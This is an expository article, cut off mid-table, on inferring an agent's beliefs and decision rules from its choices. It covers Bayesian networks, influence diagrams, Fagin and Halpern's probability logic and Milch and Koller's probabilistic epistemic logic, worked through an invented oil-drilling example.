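# Inferring an agent's beliefs and decision rules from its choices with probabilistic epistemic logic and influence diagrams

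## What does it take to read beliefs off choices?

Inferring beliefs from choices means using what an agent does to work out what it believes, what it wants and what it will probably do next. The *agent* is whoever makes the choices, such as a person or a government. The *observer* is whoever sees some of those choices and uses them to reason about the agent's mind. The subject draws on decision theory, which relates beliefs and preferences to choices, and on epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2000) combines the two in a single method of calculation.

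Suppose a walker at a fork thinks that the right-hand road leads to her village, but she is not certain, so she crosses a field to ask a farmer. Someone who sees her do this can conclude that she was unsure of the way, and with a little more information can put a number on her doubt. If the detour takes five minutes, the wrong road would lose her sixty, and she wants to lose as little time as possible on average, then asking is worthwhile only if she sees at least a one-in-twelve chance of being wrong. If the detour took twenty minutes, the same choice would imply that she saw at least a one-in-three chance. Bayesian Spectacles' *Ramsey's Farmer* recounts that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this way of measuring a person's uncertainty in a 1926 paper.

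The calculation works only because the watcher knows what the walker cares about. If the walker likes talking to farmers, her detour is no evidence about the road. Whether an observer can separate beliefs from preferences at all is a further problem.

The watcher might want to know the walker's *belief*, in this case how sure she was. Or the watcher might want to know her *decision rule*, the function from what she knows to what she does. Predicting her choice at the next fork requires the decision rule, because it also covers cases that did not arise, such as what she would have done if the farmer had been further off or if she had carried a map. Or the watcher might only want to get to the village. If the walker studies a signpost that the watcher cannot read and then goes right, her choice is evidence about the *road*. The watcher then uses her belief and decision rule only to learn a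 fact that she knows and the watcher does not.

Card players often make this last kind of inference. Jensen and Nielsen (2011), in *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty*, work through a simplified poker game in which a player must call or fold after his opponent has called. Suppose that he exchanged no cards. His opponent saw this and would have suspected him of holding a straight or better, so with three of a kind or less she would have been inclined to fold. She called, so she most probably holds something stronger, and he may do well to fold a small straight. He infers her unseen cards from her call by relying on an assumption about how she plays. Jensen and Nielsen's model represents that assumption as a table of probabilities for her actions, which encodes the policy he believes she follows.

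Leaving such inferences out can be expensive. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, recalls that the accepted model of contract bidding, published by Friedman in 1956, contained a hidden assumption that once a company knows its own bid, its competitors' bids carry no further information about what the contract is worth. Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the mistake in 1971, after analysing bidding patterns that had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases. Each rival's bid reflects that rival's own estimate of the value, so a company that outbids all the others learns that its own estimate was probably too high. This effect is now called the winner's curse.

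### Probability, networks and utility

A *random variable* is a quantity with a fixed list of possible values, exactly one of which is the true one. "Oil under this field" is a random variable with the values yes and no. The *conditional probability* P(A | B) is the probability of A supposing that B holds. It differs in general from P(B | A): nearly everyone who has drowned was near water, but very few people near water drown. *Bayes' rule* connects the two directions:

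P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. The *prior*, P(H), is the probability of H before the evidence comes in, and the *posterior*, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards.

Suppose that half of all walkers at the fork know the way. Those who know it always walk straight on, while those who don't walk on one time in five and otherwise ask. The probability that a walker passes without asking is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the probability that a walker who does so knows the way is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Now suppose that the walkers who don't know the way are proud, and walk on four times in five. The same observation then gives a probability of only 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The two results differ only because the observer has assumed something different about how lost people behave. Every inference from an action to a state of mind depends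 on such an assumption, and the question is where the observer can get it.

With more than a handful of variables, the bookkeeping becomes a problem. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 joint combinations, each needing a probability. A *Bayesian network* gets by with far fewer numbers. It is a graph with one node for each variable and arrows between the nodes, arranged so that no path of arrows returns to its starting point. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its *parents*, and each variable carries a table of its probabilities given the values of its parents. The product of all these tables is the joint distribution, that is, the probability of every combination of values:

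P(A₁, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁ | parents of A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | parents of Aₙ)

If none of the ten variables has more than three parents, eighty numbers are enough. To use the network, we set the observed variables to their values and compute the posterior for the others. Jensen and Nielsen note that this computation can grow exponentially with the number of variables, but that good algorithms make it manageable for most networks in practice.

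An arrow need not represent a cause as long as the network gives the right joint distribution, but its direction matters once someone in the model can act. In Shachter's example of a fuel tank and its gauge, the arrow can point either way and represent the same probabilities, even though filling the tank moves the needle and pushing the needle does not fill the tank. Likewise, a competent company's choice to drill in a certain place is evidence of oil there, but does not cause the oil to be there.

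What remains is a link from beliefs to actions, and *expected utility* supplies it. A *utility* is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. For an agent who has observed o and is considering action d,

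EU(d | o) = Σₓ U(x, d) × P(x | o, d)

where the sum runs over the possible states x of whatever matters to the outcome. A rational agent, in this sense, picks the action with the highest value. Briggs's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a theory of how people *should* choose, and adds that classical economics often takes it as a theory of how they *do* choose. An observer who wants to read beliefs off choices needs the economists' version. If the agent chooses badly by the standard of expected utility, the observer who assumes otherwise will attribute to it beliefs that it does not have.

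### Ann, Ben and the oil

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. It simplifies a standard exercise from Howard Raiffa's 1968 textbook, in which an oil wildcatter must decide whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill. Here the test has already taken place.

Ann sees the result of a test before she decides whether to drill for oil on a plot of land. Ben sees only whether she drills.

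| Item | Value | Who sees it before Ann acts |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | present with probability 0.3 | nobody |
| Test | positive with probability 0.9 if there is oil, 0.2 if there is none | Ann |
| Drilling | worth +60 to Ann with oil, −40 without | |
| Not drilling | worth 0 to Ann | |

Ben knows every number in the table, and he knows that Ann has read the test result, which he has not seen. Both start with a probability of 0.3 for oil, so any later difference between their opinions comes from that result. This is an example of the *common prior* assumption that all agents begin with the same probability distribution and differ only in what they have observed.

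As a Bayesian network the example is a chain, with an arrow from oil to test and another from test to drilling:

P(oil, test, drill) = P(oil) × P(test | oil) × P(drill | test)

The table gives the first two factors but not the third, Ann's decision rule. With two test results and two actions, there are four possible rules: always drill, never drill, drill only after a positive result, or drill only after a negative one. Watching her drill once excludes only the rule of never drilling. Ben may want to know how probable Ann thought oil was when she decided, which of the four rules she follows, or whether the plot has oil. He can make little progress on any of these questions until he has filled in the third factor.

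He could fill in the factor from experience of Ann, or from a hunch. According to Milch and Koller, many earlier systems for reasoning about people's plans had a human expert write down how likely the agent was to take each action in each situation. They say this relies on the expert's own understanding of how the agent decides and becomes hard to do for a complex model. They instead compute the factor from the utilities, assuming that the agent maximises its expected utility.

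### Two lines of work that met in 2000

One of the lines of work that Milch and Koller combined comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) dates the modern formal study of knowledge to work by G. H. von Wright in 1951 and names Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as its foundational text. In Hintikka's possible-worlds interpretation, an agent knows a proposition if it is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. The classical form of this logic can express that Ann knows there is oil or that she does not know it, but not that she thinks it 60 per cent likely. Later logics added probabilities. Evaluating a belief directly in these logics meant going through every state of the world that the agent considered possible, and the number of such states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

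The other line comes from the practice of advising people on hard decisions. An *influence diagram* is a Bayesian network with added nodes for the agent's decisions and utilities. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) report in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that they first used such diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The usual tool, a decision tree, needs a branch for every sequence of events, and the Gulf conflicts involved too many sequences. According to Horvitz's (2005) introduction, *From the Guest Editor…*, the founding manuscript by Ronald Howard and James Matheson circulated as a technical report from 1981 but was not published in a journal until 2005. Meanwhile, computer scientists had mostly adopted the plain Bayesian network, partly because of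 Judea Pearl's influential 1988 book. Pearl argues in *Influence Diagrams* that the original diagrams had only a mild effect on automated reasoning research because they lacked formal foundations for such things as independence and efficient inference.

Analysts used influence diagrams mainly to help a client choose well, but the same diagram can also describe somebody else's choice. In Shachter's example of a medical screening test, the patient decides on the treatment, and that choice is one more uncertain variable for the provider who offers the test.

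Milch and Koller took this second view, and their main example is also set in the Gulf. In a hypothetical crisis, Iraq buys weapons-grade anthrax. The United States is giving its troops a vaccine that it has not tested in controlled studies, for ethical reasons, but Iraq may have run such tests. An American analyst asks how probable it is that the vaccine works, given that Iraq has bought the anthrax. This is Ben's question about the oil in another setting. The analyst also asks whether Iraq thinks there is a probability of at least 0.3 that, if it starts work on a missile, the United States will be at least 90 per cent sure that Iraq has the anthrax. This second question is about a belief about a belief, with a probability at each level. The analyst needs a logic to state it precisely and a model of what Iraq would do and what each side would see to answer it.

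The observer must supply the influence diagram, including its variables, its arrows, the probability tables for everything that is not a decision, and what each party has observed at each stage. The method assumes that all parties share the prior, and that only one party makes decisions and reasons perfectly. The observer must also know the agent's utilities, except for a few unknowns that can be represented as *preference nodes*. A preference node is a variable with a short list of possible values, such as whether Iraq's aversion to dealing with criminal arms sellers is high or low, and the agent knows its actual value but the observer does not. The method then produces a decision rule for every decision, and a Bayesian network in which the agent's actions are ordinary variables with tables derived from those rules. The observer can use this network to compute the probability of any fact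 in the model, or of any statement about what somebody believes, given the actions seen so far.

Milch and Koller illustrated the method on the Gulf scenario with parameters they chose themselves, and did not compare its output with real decisions. At this stage, the case for the method is that its conclusions follow from its assumptions, and much depends on those assumptions. They also let the observer conclude something from a single act. Suryadi and Gmytrasiewicz, who had used influence diagrams to model other agents a year earlier, tried to learn the diagram itself, which required observations of many similar decisions.

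## How can a logic say what an agent believes, and how strongly?

The truth of the sentence "Ben is fairly sure that Ann expects to find oil" depends on what Ann has seen, how probable that makes oil for her, and what Ben knows about both, not just on whether there is oil. A logic of belief needs formulas for such sentences and rules that determine whether a formula is true in a given situation.

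### Knowledge without degrees

Hintikka's rule for knowledge starts from a set of *possible worlds*, or *states*, in each of which every statement under discussion is either true or false. The oil example, leaving out the drilling for now, has four worlds, because oil may be present or absent and the test may be positive or negative. For each agent, an *accessibility relation* links every world to the worlds that the agent cannot rule out there. The formula K{a} φ, meaning "agent a knows φ", is true in a world if φ is true in every world that a cannot rule out there.

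Ann has read the test result. If it was positive, she can rule out only the two worlds with a negative result, so she knows that the test was positive but not whether there is oil. Ben cannot rule out any of the four worlds, but Ann knows her result in all of them, so he knows that she knows it. The same rule covers this case, because "Ann knows that the test was positive" is true in some worlds and false in others, and can therefore be part of a statement about Ben. Statements can be nested much more deeply, as in a sentence about the Watergate scandal that the textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* puts into symbols, in which John Dean does not know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows of the burglary.

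Logicians usually assume that accessibility is an *equivalence relation*, which divides the worlds into separate cells. An agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a cell. Under this assumption, whatever an agent knows is true, and for any statement, she knows whether she knows it.

Because the logic has no degrees of belief, after either test result it yields only that Ann does not know whether there is oil. Yet by Bayes' rule, the probability of oil is about 0.66 after a positive result and about 0.05 after a negative one. De Carvalho Ferreira, Fisher and van der Hoek (2007) note in *Specifying and Reasoning about Uncertain Agents* that in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, an agent cannot distinguish evenly balanced evidence from a near-certainty with one negligible exception. An observer needs that distinction to explain why somebody drilled.

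### Fagin and Halpern's logic

Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, kept the knowledge operator and added formulas of the form

a₁ × P{i}(φ₁) + … + aₙ × P{i}(φₙ) ≥ r

where P{i}(φ) is agent i's probability for φ and the other numbers are constants. Such a *linear inequality* can compare two probabilities without giving the value of either. If Ann owns two fields, the formula P{Ann}(north) − 2 × P{Ann}(south) ≥ 0 means that she thinks oil at least twice as likely in the north field as in the south. The formulas inside P{i} may themselves mention knowledge and probability, so beliefs about beliefs are available too.

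In a model of this logic, each agent has a probability space at each world, which consists of a set of worlds, called the *sample space*, and an assignment of probabilities to some of its subsets. The sample space need not include every world the agent considers possible. Pacuit and Sack (2009), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, show why this is useful with an example from Fagin and Halpern's paper. One player secretly receives a bit, 0 or 1, then tosses a fair coin and looks at it. He performs one action if the coin matches the bit (heads for 1, tails for 0) and a different action if it does not. A second player watches, but sees neither the bit nor the coin.

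The probability she should assign to a match depends on her sample space. The coin is fair, but she has no information about how the bit was selected. If her sample space contains all four combinations of bit and coin, and she assigns no probability to the bit, then heads has a probability of one half but a match has no defined probability. If her sample space instead contains only the two worlds with the actual bit, a match has a probability of one half whichever two worlds these are. She doesn't know which two they are, but she still knows the probability of a match without assigning any probability to the bit.

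Fagin and Halpern's framework lets the modeller choose what conditions link knowledge and probability. If the sample space contains only worlds that the agent considers possible, the agent gives probability 1 to everything it knows. If the agent also has the same probability space in all the worlds it cannot tell apart, it knows its own probabilities. This second condition fails for the watching player when her sample space depends on a bit she has not seen. The condition is natural for a *degree of belief*, because Ann should know how likely she thinks oil is.

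The main axioms, as Pacuit and Sack set them out, fall into three groups.

| Subject | What the axioms provide |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | If an agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ; what it knows is true; it knows what it knows and what it does not know |
| Probability | No probability is negative; a logical truth has probability 1; P{i}(φ and ψ) + P{i}(φ and not ψ) = P{i}(φ); provably equivalent formulas have equal probabilities |
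| Inequalities | One may reorder terms, add two inequalities together, or multiply an inequality by a positive number |

These axioms are *complete*, meaning that they suffice to derive every formula that is true in all models. The proof builds a finite model for any formula that the axioms do not refute. The probabilities of the worlds in this model are unknowns, and each statement about an agent's probabilities becomes an inequality between them. Any solution to these inequalities gives the probabilities the model needs. If there were no solution, we could use the axioms to derive a contradiction by following the same steps as an algorithm that searches for a solution. For example, suppose a formula says that Ann gives oil a probability of at least 0.7 and no oil at least 0.4. Adding the two inequalities gives a total of at least 1.1, but the axioms for probability make the total exactly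 1.

*A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, 1988) showed that deciding whether a formula can be true at all is NP-complete for an earlier logic with probabilities but no knowledge operator. This makes the problem about as hard as it is for ordinary propositional logic. Combining probability with knowledge can make it harder. According to *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026), Fagin and Halpern proved that deciding validity is EXPTIME-complete for some of these combined logics, so the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case. For logics with quantifiers such as "every company" and "some company", *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) reports that no complete system of finite rules exists, so it uses rules with infinitely many premises.

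### The language and models of PEL

Milch and Koller avoid most of these difficulties by giving their observer a complete model of the situation. The observer only needs to find how probable a formula is in that model, not prove that it holds in all models, so PEL has no proof system of its own. Milch and Koller describe PEL as essentially a special case of Fagin and Halpern's logic.

To set up the language, the modeller lists some random variables, each with finitely many possible values, a set of agents, and a number of observation stages for each agent. The formulas are then:

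- X = v, where X is a variable and v one of its values;
- not φ, and φ or ψ, from which one can define "and";
- BelCond{a, i, ≥ r}(φ | ψ), which means that agent a, at stage i, gives φ a probability of at least r on the supposition that ψ is true.

Milch and Koller write the indices shown here in braces as subscripts and superscripts. Plain belief, Bel{a, i, ≥ r}(φ), is shorthand for the case where the condition ψ is trivially true. The language has no separate operator for knowledge.

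A model has four parts: a set S of states; a value for every variable in every state; an accessibility relation for each agent at each stage, which is again an equivalence relation; and one probability distribution P over S. Variables keep their values from stage to stage, so a quantity that changes over time needs a separate variable for each time. Milch and Koller also assume *perfect recall*, meaning that an agent who can tell two states apart at one stage can do so at every later stage.

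The distribution P belongs to no agent in particular: it is the common prior. To get an agent's own probabilities, one conditions P on what that agent has observed. Let C be the set of states that agent a cannot distinguish from the actual state s at stage i. The agent's *local distribution* gives each state s′ in C the probability

p(s′) = P(s′) / P(C)

and gives every state outside C the probability zero. Whether real agents ever share a prior is a matter of dispute, and Milch and Koller concede that the assumption is controversial.

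In the oil example, we get P by multiplying the probabilities for oil and for the test. Ann's cell consists of the two states that share her test result.

| State | P | Ann's probability for oil | Ben's probability for oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, test positive | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No oil, test positive | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Oil, test negative | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| No oil, test negative | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

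For instance, 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) is about 0.66. Ben has seen nothing yet, so his cell is all of S and his local distribution is P.

The first two kinds of formula have the usual truth rules. X = v is true in a state where X has the value v, "not φ" is true where φ is false, and "φ or ψ" is true where at least one of them is true. BelCond{a, i, ≥ r}(φ | ψ) is true in a state s if a's local distribution at s gives ψ a probability above zero and gives φ a conditional probability of at least r given ψ.

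A conditional belief differs from a belief in an "if … then" statement. Ben's probability for oil given a positive test is 0.66. Logicians usually read "if the test is positive, there is oil" as "the test is negative or there is oil". That statement is false only in the second state of the table, so Ben gives it a probability of 0.86. Most of that probability comes from negative results, which have no bearing on how strongly a positive result would indicate oil.

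By Milch and Koller's account, PEL gives up Fagin and Halpern's linear inequalities and gains conditional belief. The gain is mostly one of convenience. Multiplying out the definition of conditional probability turns BelCond{a, i, ≥ r}(φ | ψ) into two inequalities,

P{a}(φ and ψ) − r × P{a}(ψ) ≥ 0 and P{a}(ψ) > 0,

and both are already in Fagin and Halpern's language if r is a fraction. What PEL gives up is more substantial, since it has no general way to state weighted comparisons such as the one between Ann's two fields. It also lacks the watching player's option of having no probability for the bit. The prior P must give every state a number, even where nobody has grounds for one.

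### When the condition has probability zero

Suppose Ann's test was negative, and Ben asks whether she gives oil a probability of at least 0.5 conditional on a positive result. She has ruled out every state with a positive result, so that condition has probability zero for her and the conditional probability is undefined. Milch and Koller count the belief formula as false in such cases, whatever the threshold r, even r = 0. The corresponding formula for no oil is also false.

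If Bel{Ann, 1, ≥ 0.5}(Oil = yes) is false, Ann's probability for oil must be below 0.5, because the condition of an unconditional belief is trivially true. But if it is false that Ann believes in oil to degree at least 0.5 given a positive test, she may either believe in it to a lower degree or have no conditional degree of belief at all. Ben can find out which by evaluating the conditional formula with r = 0, which is true exactly when the condition has a probability above zero.

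### Beliefs about beliefs

Bel{Ann, 1, ≥ 0.6}(Oil = yes) is true in the two states with a positive test, and these have a total probability of 0.41. A belief of Ben's can therefore be about this formula just as it can be about the oil:

Bel{Ben, 1, ≥ 0.4}(Bel{Ann, 1, ≥ 0.6}(Oil = yes))

This formula means that Ben, who has seen nothing yet, thinks it at least 40 per cent likely that Ann, who has seen the test, thinks oil at least 60 per cent likely. It is true in every state, so Ann is certain of it. After a positive result, she knows that she gives oil a probability of 0.66 and that Ben thinks it more likely than not that she gives it a much lower one.

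A condition can go in too:

BelCond{Ben, 1, ≥ 0.9}(Bel{Ann, 1, ≥ 0.6}(Oil = yes) | Oil = yes)

Here Ben thinks that if there is oil, Ann is at least 90 per cent likely to give it a probability of 0.6 or more. This is true because the test detects oil nine times in ten. Milch and Koller's question about whether Iraq expects the United States to realise that it has anthrax takes the same form, with the condition that Iraq starts work on the missile. The English question is vague about timing, but the formula has to specify which stage of each country's observations it concerns.

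An agent can know that something is false and still think that another agent might give it some probability. In an example from Zhou (2007), *Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces*, two players each toss a coin and look only at their own. The first player's coin is fair, and the second player's lands heads twice as often as tails. Both coins land heads. The first player can see his own coin, so he knows that they did not both land tails. But he gives a probability of one third to the second player's coin having landed tails, and in that case the second player would give a probability of one half to both coins having landed tails.

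This works because a player's probabilities differ from state to state. If Ann's probabilities were the same in every state, Ben could not be uncertain about them. De Carvalho Ferreira and colleagues designed a logic for a single agent that uses one probability distribution for all worlds. They show that every nested belief in this logic is equivalent to some formula without nesting.

### Type spaces

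In the 1960s, before logicians wrote axioms for such structures, the economist John Harsanyi introduced *type spaces* to analyse games in which the players lack information about one another. A type space assigns each agent, at each state, a probability distribution over the states. Since every agent has a distribution at each of those states too, the space also determines what each agent believes about the others' beliefs, what it believes about their beliefs about its own, and so on without end. PEL models are type spaces in which all the distributions come from conditioning a single prior. Type spaces in general can also represent agents with different priors.

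Heifetz and Mongin's *The Modal Logic of Probability* gives a logic for these spaces. Its operators mean "the probability is at least α", as in PEL, but it has no linear inequalities or conditional belief. Axioms are harder to find for such a small language. Robert Aumann had proposed a natural-looking list, which Heifetz and Mongin show is incomplete. For example, his axioms don't imply that if "φ and ψ" has a probability of at most 0.2 and "φ and not ψ" at most 0.3, then φ has at most 0.5. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, this follows by adding the two inequalities. Heifetz and Mongin add a more complicated axiom based on counting. If every state belongs to as many events on one list as on another, the probabilities on the two lists must have the same sum. This axiom makes their system complete, and an algorithm can decide which formulas are provable in it.

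Finite proofs still cannot expose every contradiction in an infinite set of statements. Suppose an infinite list says that φ has a probability of at least 0.4, at least 0.49, at least 0.499 and so on, and also that its probability is below 0.5. The list is contradictory, but every finite part of it is consistent, and a finite proof can use only a finite part. Zhou shows that this kind of problem remains even when formulas can mention only finitely many numbers. De Carvalho Ferreira and colleagues remove it by restricting the models instead, so that probabilities can take only finitely many values. The problem doesn't affect Ben, because he only evaluates finite formulas in a model he already has.

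### How sure is sure enough to believe?

None of these operators exactly matches the everyday word "believes". An obvious proposal is to pick a threshold, such as 0.9, and say that Ann believes whatever she gives at least that probability.

Suppose she considers a fair lottery with ten tickets, exactly one of which will win. She gives "ticket 1 will lose" a probability of 0.9, so she believes it, and she believes the same of every other ticket. But she gives "tickets 1 and 2 will both lose" only 0.8, which is below the threshold, and she gives "all ten tickets will lose" zero. An agent can therefore believe each of several statements without believing their conjunction, which means that belief above a threshold is not closed under conjunction. In general, if an agent gives each of two statements a probability of 0.9, their conjunction must have a probability of at least 0.8, but with ten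 such statements the lower bound falls to zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that changing the threshold does not help, because for every threshold below 1 some lottery is large enough to cause the same problem. Anyone who wants belief to be closed under conjunction has to equate it with probability 1. PEL keeps the thresholds and gives up closure, which causes few problems for an observer as long as he computes the probability of a conjunction directly instead of combining separate beliefs.

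Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets define belief as probability 1. People sometimes learn that something they were certain of is false, and in this logic an agent who does so must condition on an event to which she gave probability zero. Baltag and Smets therefore treat conditional probability as basic and use *Popper functions*, which assign a value even when the condition has probability zero. For example, Ann might give probability 1 to her laboratory having tested the right sample, and zero to both a mix-up and a fraud. She can still hold that if the sample was wrong, a mix-up is three times as likely as a fraud. In PEL the corresponding formula would be false for every threshold.

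### When events change the model

In a PEL model, an agent learns by moving from one observation stage to the next, and the modeller has to include from the start everything the agent might observe. In *dynamic epistemic logics*, the modeller instead describes an event separately and uses it to transform the model. These logics have formulas that mean "after this event, φ is true".

The version by Johan van Benthem, Jelle Gerbrandy and Barteld Kooi, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, uses three kinds of probability. The *prior probability* is the agent's probability for a world before the event. The *occurrence probability* is the chance that such a world would produce the event. The *observation probability* expresses the agent's uncertainty about which event it has just witnessed. Each state of the new model is a pair of an old world and an event. Its new probability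 is the product of these three probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the pairs add up to 1.

Suppose Ben is in the next room when Ann opens the envelope with her test result. She cheers with probability 0.8 if it is positive and 0.1 if it is negative, and if she doesn't cheer, she groans. Ben hears a muffled sound that he takes to be a cheer with probability 0.7 and a groan with probability 0.3.

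| Result and sound | Prior × occurrence × observation | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, cheer | 0.41 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.230 |
| Positive, groan | 0.41 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.025 |
| Negative, cheer | 0.59 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.041 |
| Negative, groan | 0.59 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.159 |

The products add up to about 0.455, and the two positive cases make up 0.254 of that, so Ben's probability for a positive test rises from 0.41 to about 0.56. If he had heard the cheer clearly, it would have risen to about 0.85.

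Baltag and Smets multiply old and new information in a similar way when the two are compatible. When they conflict, the new information overrides the old. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi's approach has a complete set of axioms, even in a version with linear inequalities. According to the encyclopedia, whether Baltag and Smets's full language also has one was still an open question in 2016.

In PEL, the modeller can handle Ben's case by treating the muffled sound as one more variable that Ben observes at a later stage. The dynamic logics are more useful for studying the events themselves, for instance to compare a public announcement with a private one. Either way, the modeller must specify how likely Ann is to cheer.

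### Agents who never make a mistake

All the standard models above idealise the agent as *logically omniscient*. Since knowledge is truth in every accessible world, an agent who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, however long the proof. Likewise, a formula's probability depends only on the set of worlds in which it is true, so an agent must give the same probability to any two logically equivalent formulas, even if nobody has noticed the equivalence. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* credits Mikaël Cozic with observing in 2005 that the standard models of probability share this defect with the models of knowledge.

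That work examines two remedies for the probabilistic case. The first adds a list of the formulas that the agent is *aware* of, and credits the agent with explicit beliefs only about those. The second lets the agent assign some probability to *impossible worlds*, in which the laws of logic fail and a sum can have the wrong answer. Both can represent an agent with limited powers of reasoning. But somebody has to supply the list or the impossible worlds, and an observer who has seen only a few of the agent's actions would have little to base them on.

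PEL has neither remedy, and Milch and Koller list perfect reasoning among the assumptions they would like to relax. The assumption matters even in the oil example. Many people who hear that a test detects oil nine times in ten will take a positive result to mean that oil is 90 per cent likely, forgetting that it was only 30 per cent likely before the test. If Ann reasons like this, her degree of belief is 0.9, but Ben's model puts it at 0.66. He will therefore underestimate how much she would pay to drill.

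## How can belief statements be computed without listing every possible world?

The oil example has two yes-or-no variables, so Ben can check any belief formula against a table of four states. With n such variables there are 2ⁿ states, or more than a billion for thirty variables. Nested beliefs add to the work, because to decide whether Ben thinks Ann expects oil, we would have to go through every state Ben considers possible and, for each one, every state Ann considers possible there.

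A Bayesian network avoids listing every possible world, but it doesn't represent who knows what and has no nodes for beliefs. Milch and Koller add both by describing an agent's knowledge with a list of variables and turning each belief formula into an extra node. This *indicator node* is true in exactly the states where the formula is true, so the observer can compute its probability like that of any other variable.

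### Knowing the values of variables

An accessibility relation over a billion states is far too large to write down. Milch and Koller therefore assume that it always has a simple form. At each stage i, agent a has an *observation set* O{a, i}, which is a set of variables, and

a cannot distinguish s from s′ at stage i ⇔ X(s) = X(s′) for every X in O{a, i}.

Ann's observation set contains only the test, and Ben's is empty. Perfect recall now means that each of an agent's observation sets contains its earlier ones. In the Gulf scenario, Iraq starts by knowing whether the vaccine works. It then learns, in order, whether it has bought the anthrax, whether it has begun work on the missile, whether the weapons plant has caught fire and the missile is finished, whether it has attacked, and how many casualties there were. The United States starts with an empty set, then sees whether there is a fire,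 and finally learns about the attack and the casualties.

The observation sets are the same in every state, so every agent knows which variables the others have seen. Ben may not know Ann's test result, but he cannot doubt that she has read it. Milch and Koller call this assumption unrealistic in many cases and add variables to represent such doubts.

The assumption also excludes some kinds of partial information. Suppose a laboratory runs two tests and tells Ann only whether both were positive. Her observation set can't represent this using the two tests alone, because including either one gives her too much information and including neither gives her too little. The modeller can solve this by adding a third variable, "both positive", with arrows from the two tests, and putting only that variable in her set.

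*Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence* (van der Meyden, 2016) proves that a repair of this kind always exists for finite models of knowledge without probabilities. The construction adds a variable for every world and another for every cell of every agent's accessibility relation, and lets each agent observe the variables for its own cells. All formulas about the original variables keep their truth values. But a model with a variable for every world is no smaller than a list of worlds, so the observation-set form saves work only when a short list of variables describes what the agents know.

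### Building a node for a formula

Milch and Koller's algorithm, CreateNode, takes a network and a formula and adds an indicator node for the formula. If the formula has parts, the algorithm first calls itself on each part, working from the inside out. If a formula already has a node, CreateNode reuses it.

| Formula | Parents of the new node | The new node is true when |
|---|---|---|
| X = v | X | X has the value v |
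| not φ | the node for φ | that node is false |
| φ or ψ | the nodes for φ and ψ | at least one of them is true |
| BelCond{a, i, ≥ r}(φ given ψ) | the relevant variables in O{a, i} | their values make φ at least r probable, given ψ |

The first three kinds of node are simple logic gates. For a belief formula, CreateNode has more to do:

1. It creates nodes for φ and ψ.
2. It finds the variables in the agent's observation set that are relevant to φ, and makes them the parents of the new node.
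3. It sets the node for ψ to true and computes the probability of φ for each combination of the parents' values.
4. Where this probability is at least r, it gives the new node a probability of 1 of being true, and elsewhere a probability of 0.

The new node has no arrow from the node for φ. Ann's belief about oil depends on what she has seen, and two states that differ only in whether there is oil must give her the same belief.

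To evaluate the formula Bel{Ann, 1, ≥ 0.6}(Oil = yes), CreateNode first adds a node for "Oil = yes". Ann has observed the test, which is relevant to oil, so the test becomes the parent of her belief node. The probability of oil is 0.659 after a positive test and 0.051 after a negative one. Only the first meets the 0.6 threshold, so the belief node is true exactly when the test is positive, which has probability 0.41.

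Now take the nested formula from before, about Ben's belief:

Bel{Ben, 1, ≥ 0.4}(Bel{Ann, 1, ≥ 0.6}(Oil = yes))

Ann's belief already has a node, so the algorithm treats it as an ordinary variable and does not go back to her possible states. Ben has seen nothing, so the node for his belief has no parents, and CreateNode needs only one probability, 0.41. This is above the threshold of 0.4, so the node is true with certainty, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have made it false with certainty.

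If Ben finds out at a second stage whether there is oil, his new node about the same belief of Ann's has oil as its parent. Ann's node has a probability of 0.9 if there is oil and 0.2 if there is none. So if there is oil, Ben thinks it at least 80 per cent likely that Ann expected it, but if there is none, he does not.

The observer can also *assert* a formula by setting its node to true as evidence. If a trustworthy colleague of Ann's tells Ben that Ann gives oil a probability of at least 0.6, Ben sets that node to true. He can then infer the test result, and his own probability for oil rises from 0.3 to 0.659.

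Such evidence must stay out of the network while CreateNode fills in the tables, or the agents in the model would receive the observer's information. Keeping it separate lets the observer ask about other people's mistakes. For example, Milch and Koller mention asking how probable it is that the United States will believe the vaccine works, given that it does not.

### Discarding irrelevant observations

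A belief node's table needs one row for each combination of its parents' values, so leaving out irrelevant observations can make the table much smaller. CreateNode identifies these observations with *d-separation*, a test that uses only the network's arrows, not its probabilities.

Information can pass between two variables along any path of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. What the agent knows can block or open a path, depending on how the arrows meet.

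| Arrangement | Example | When the path is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | oil → test → laboratory's bill | when the test is known |
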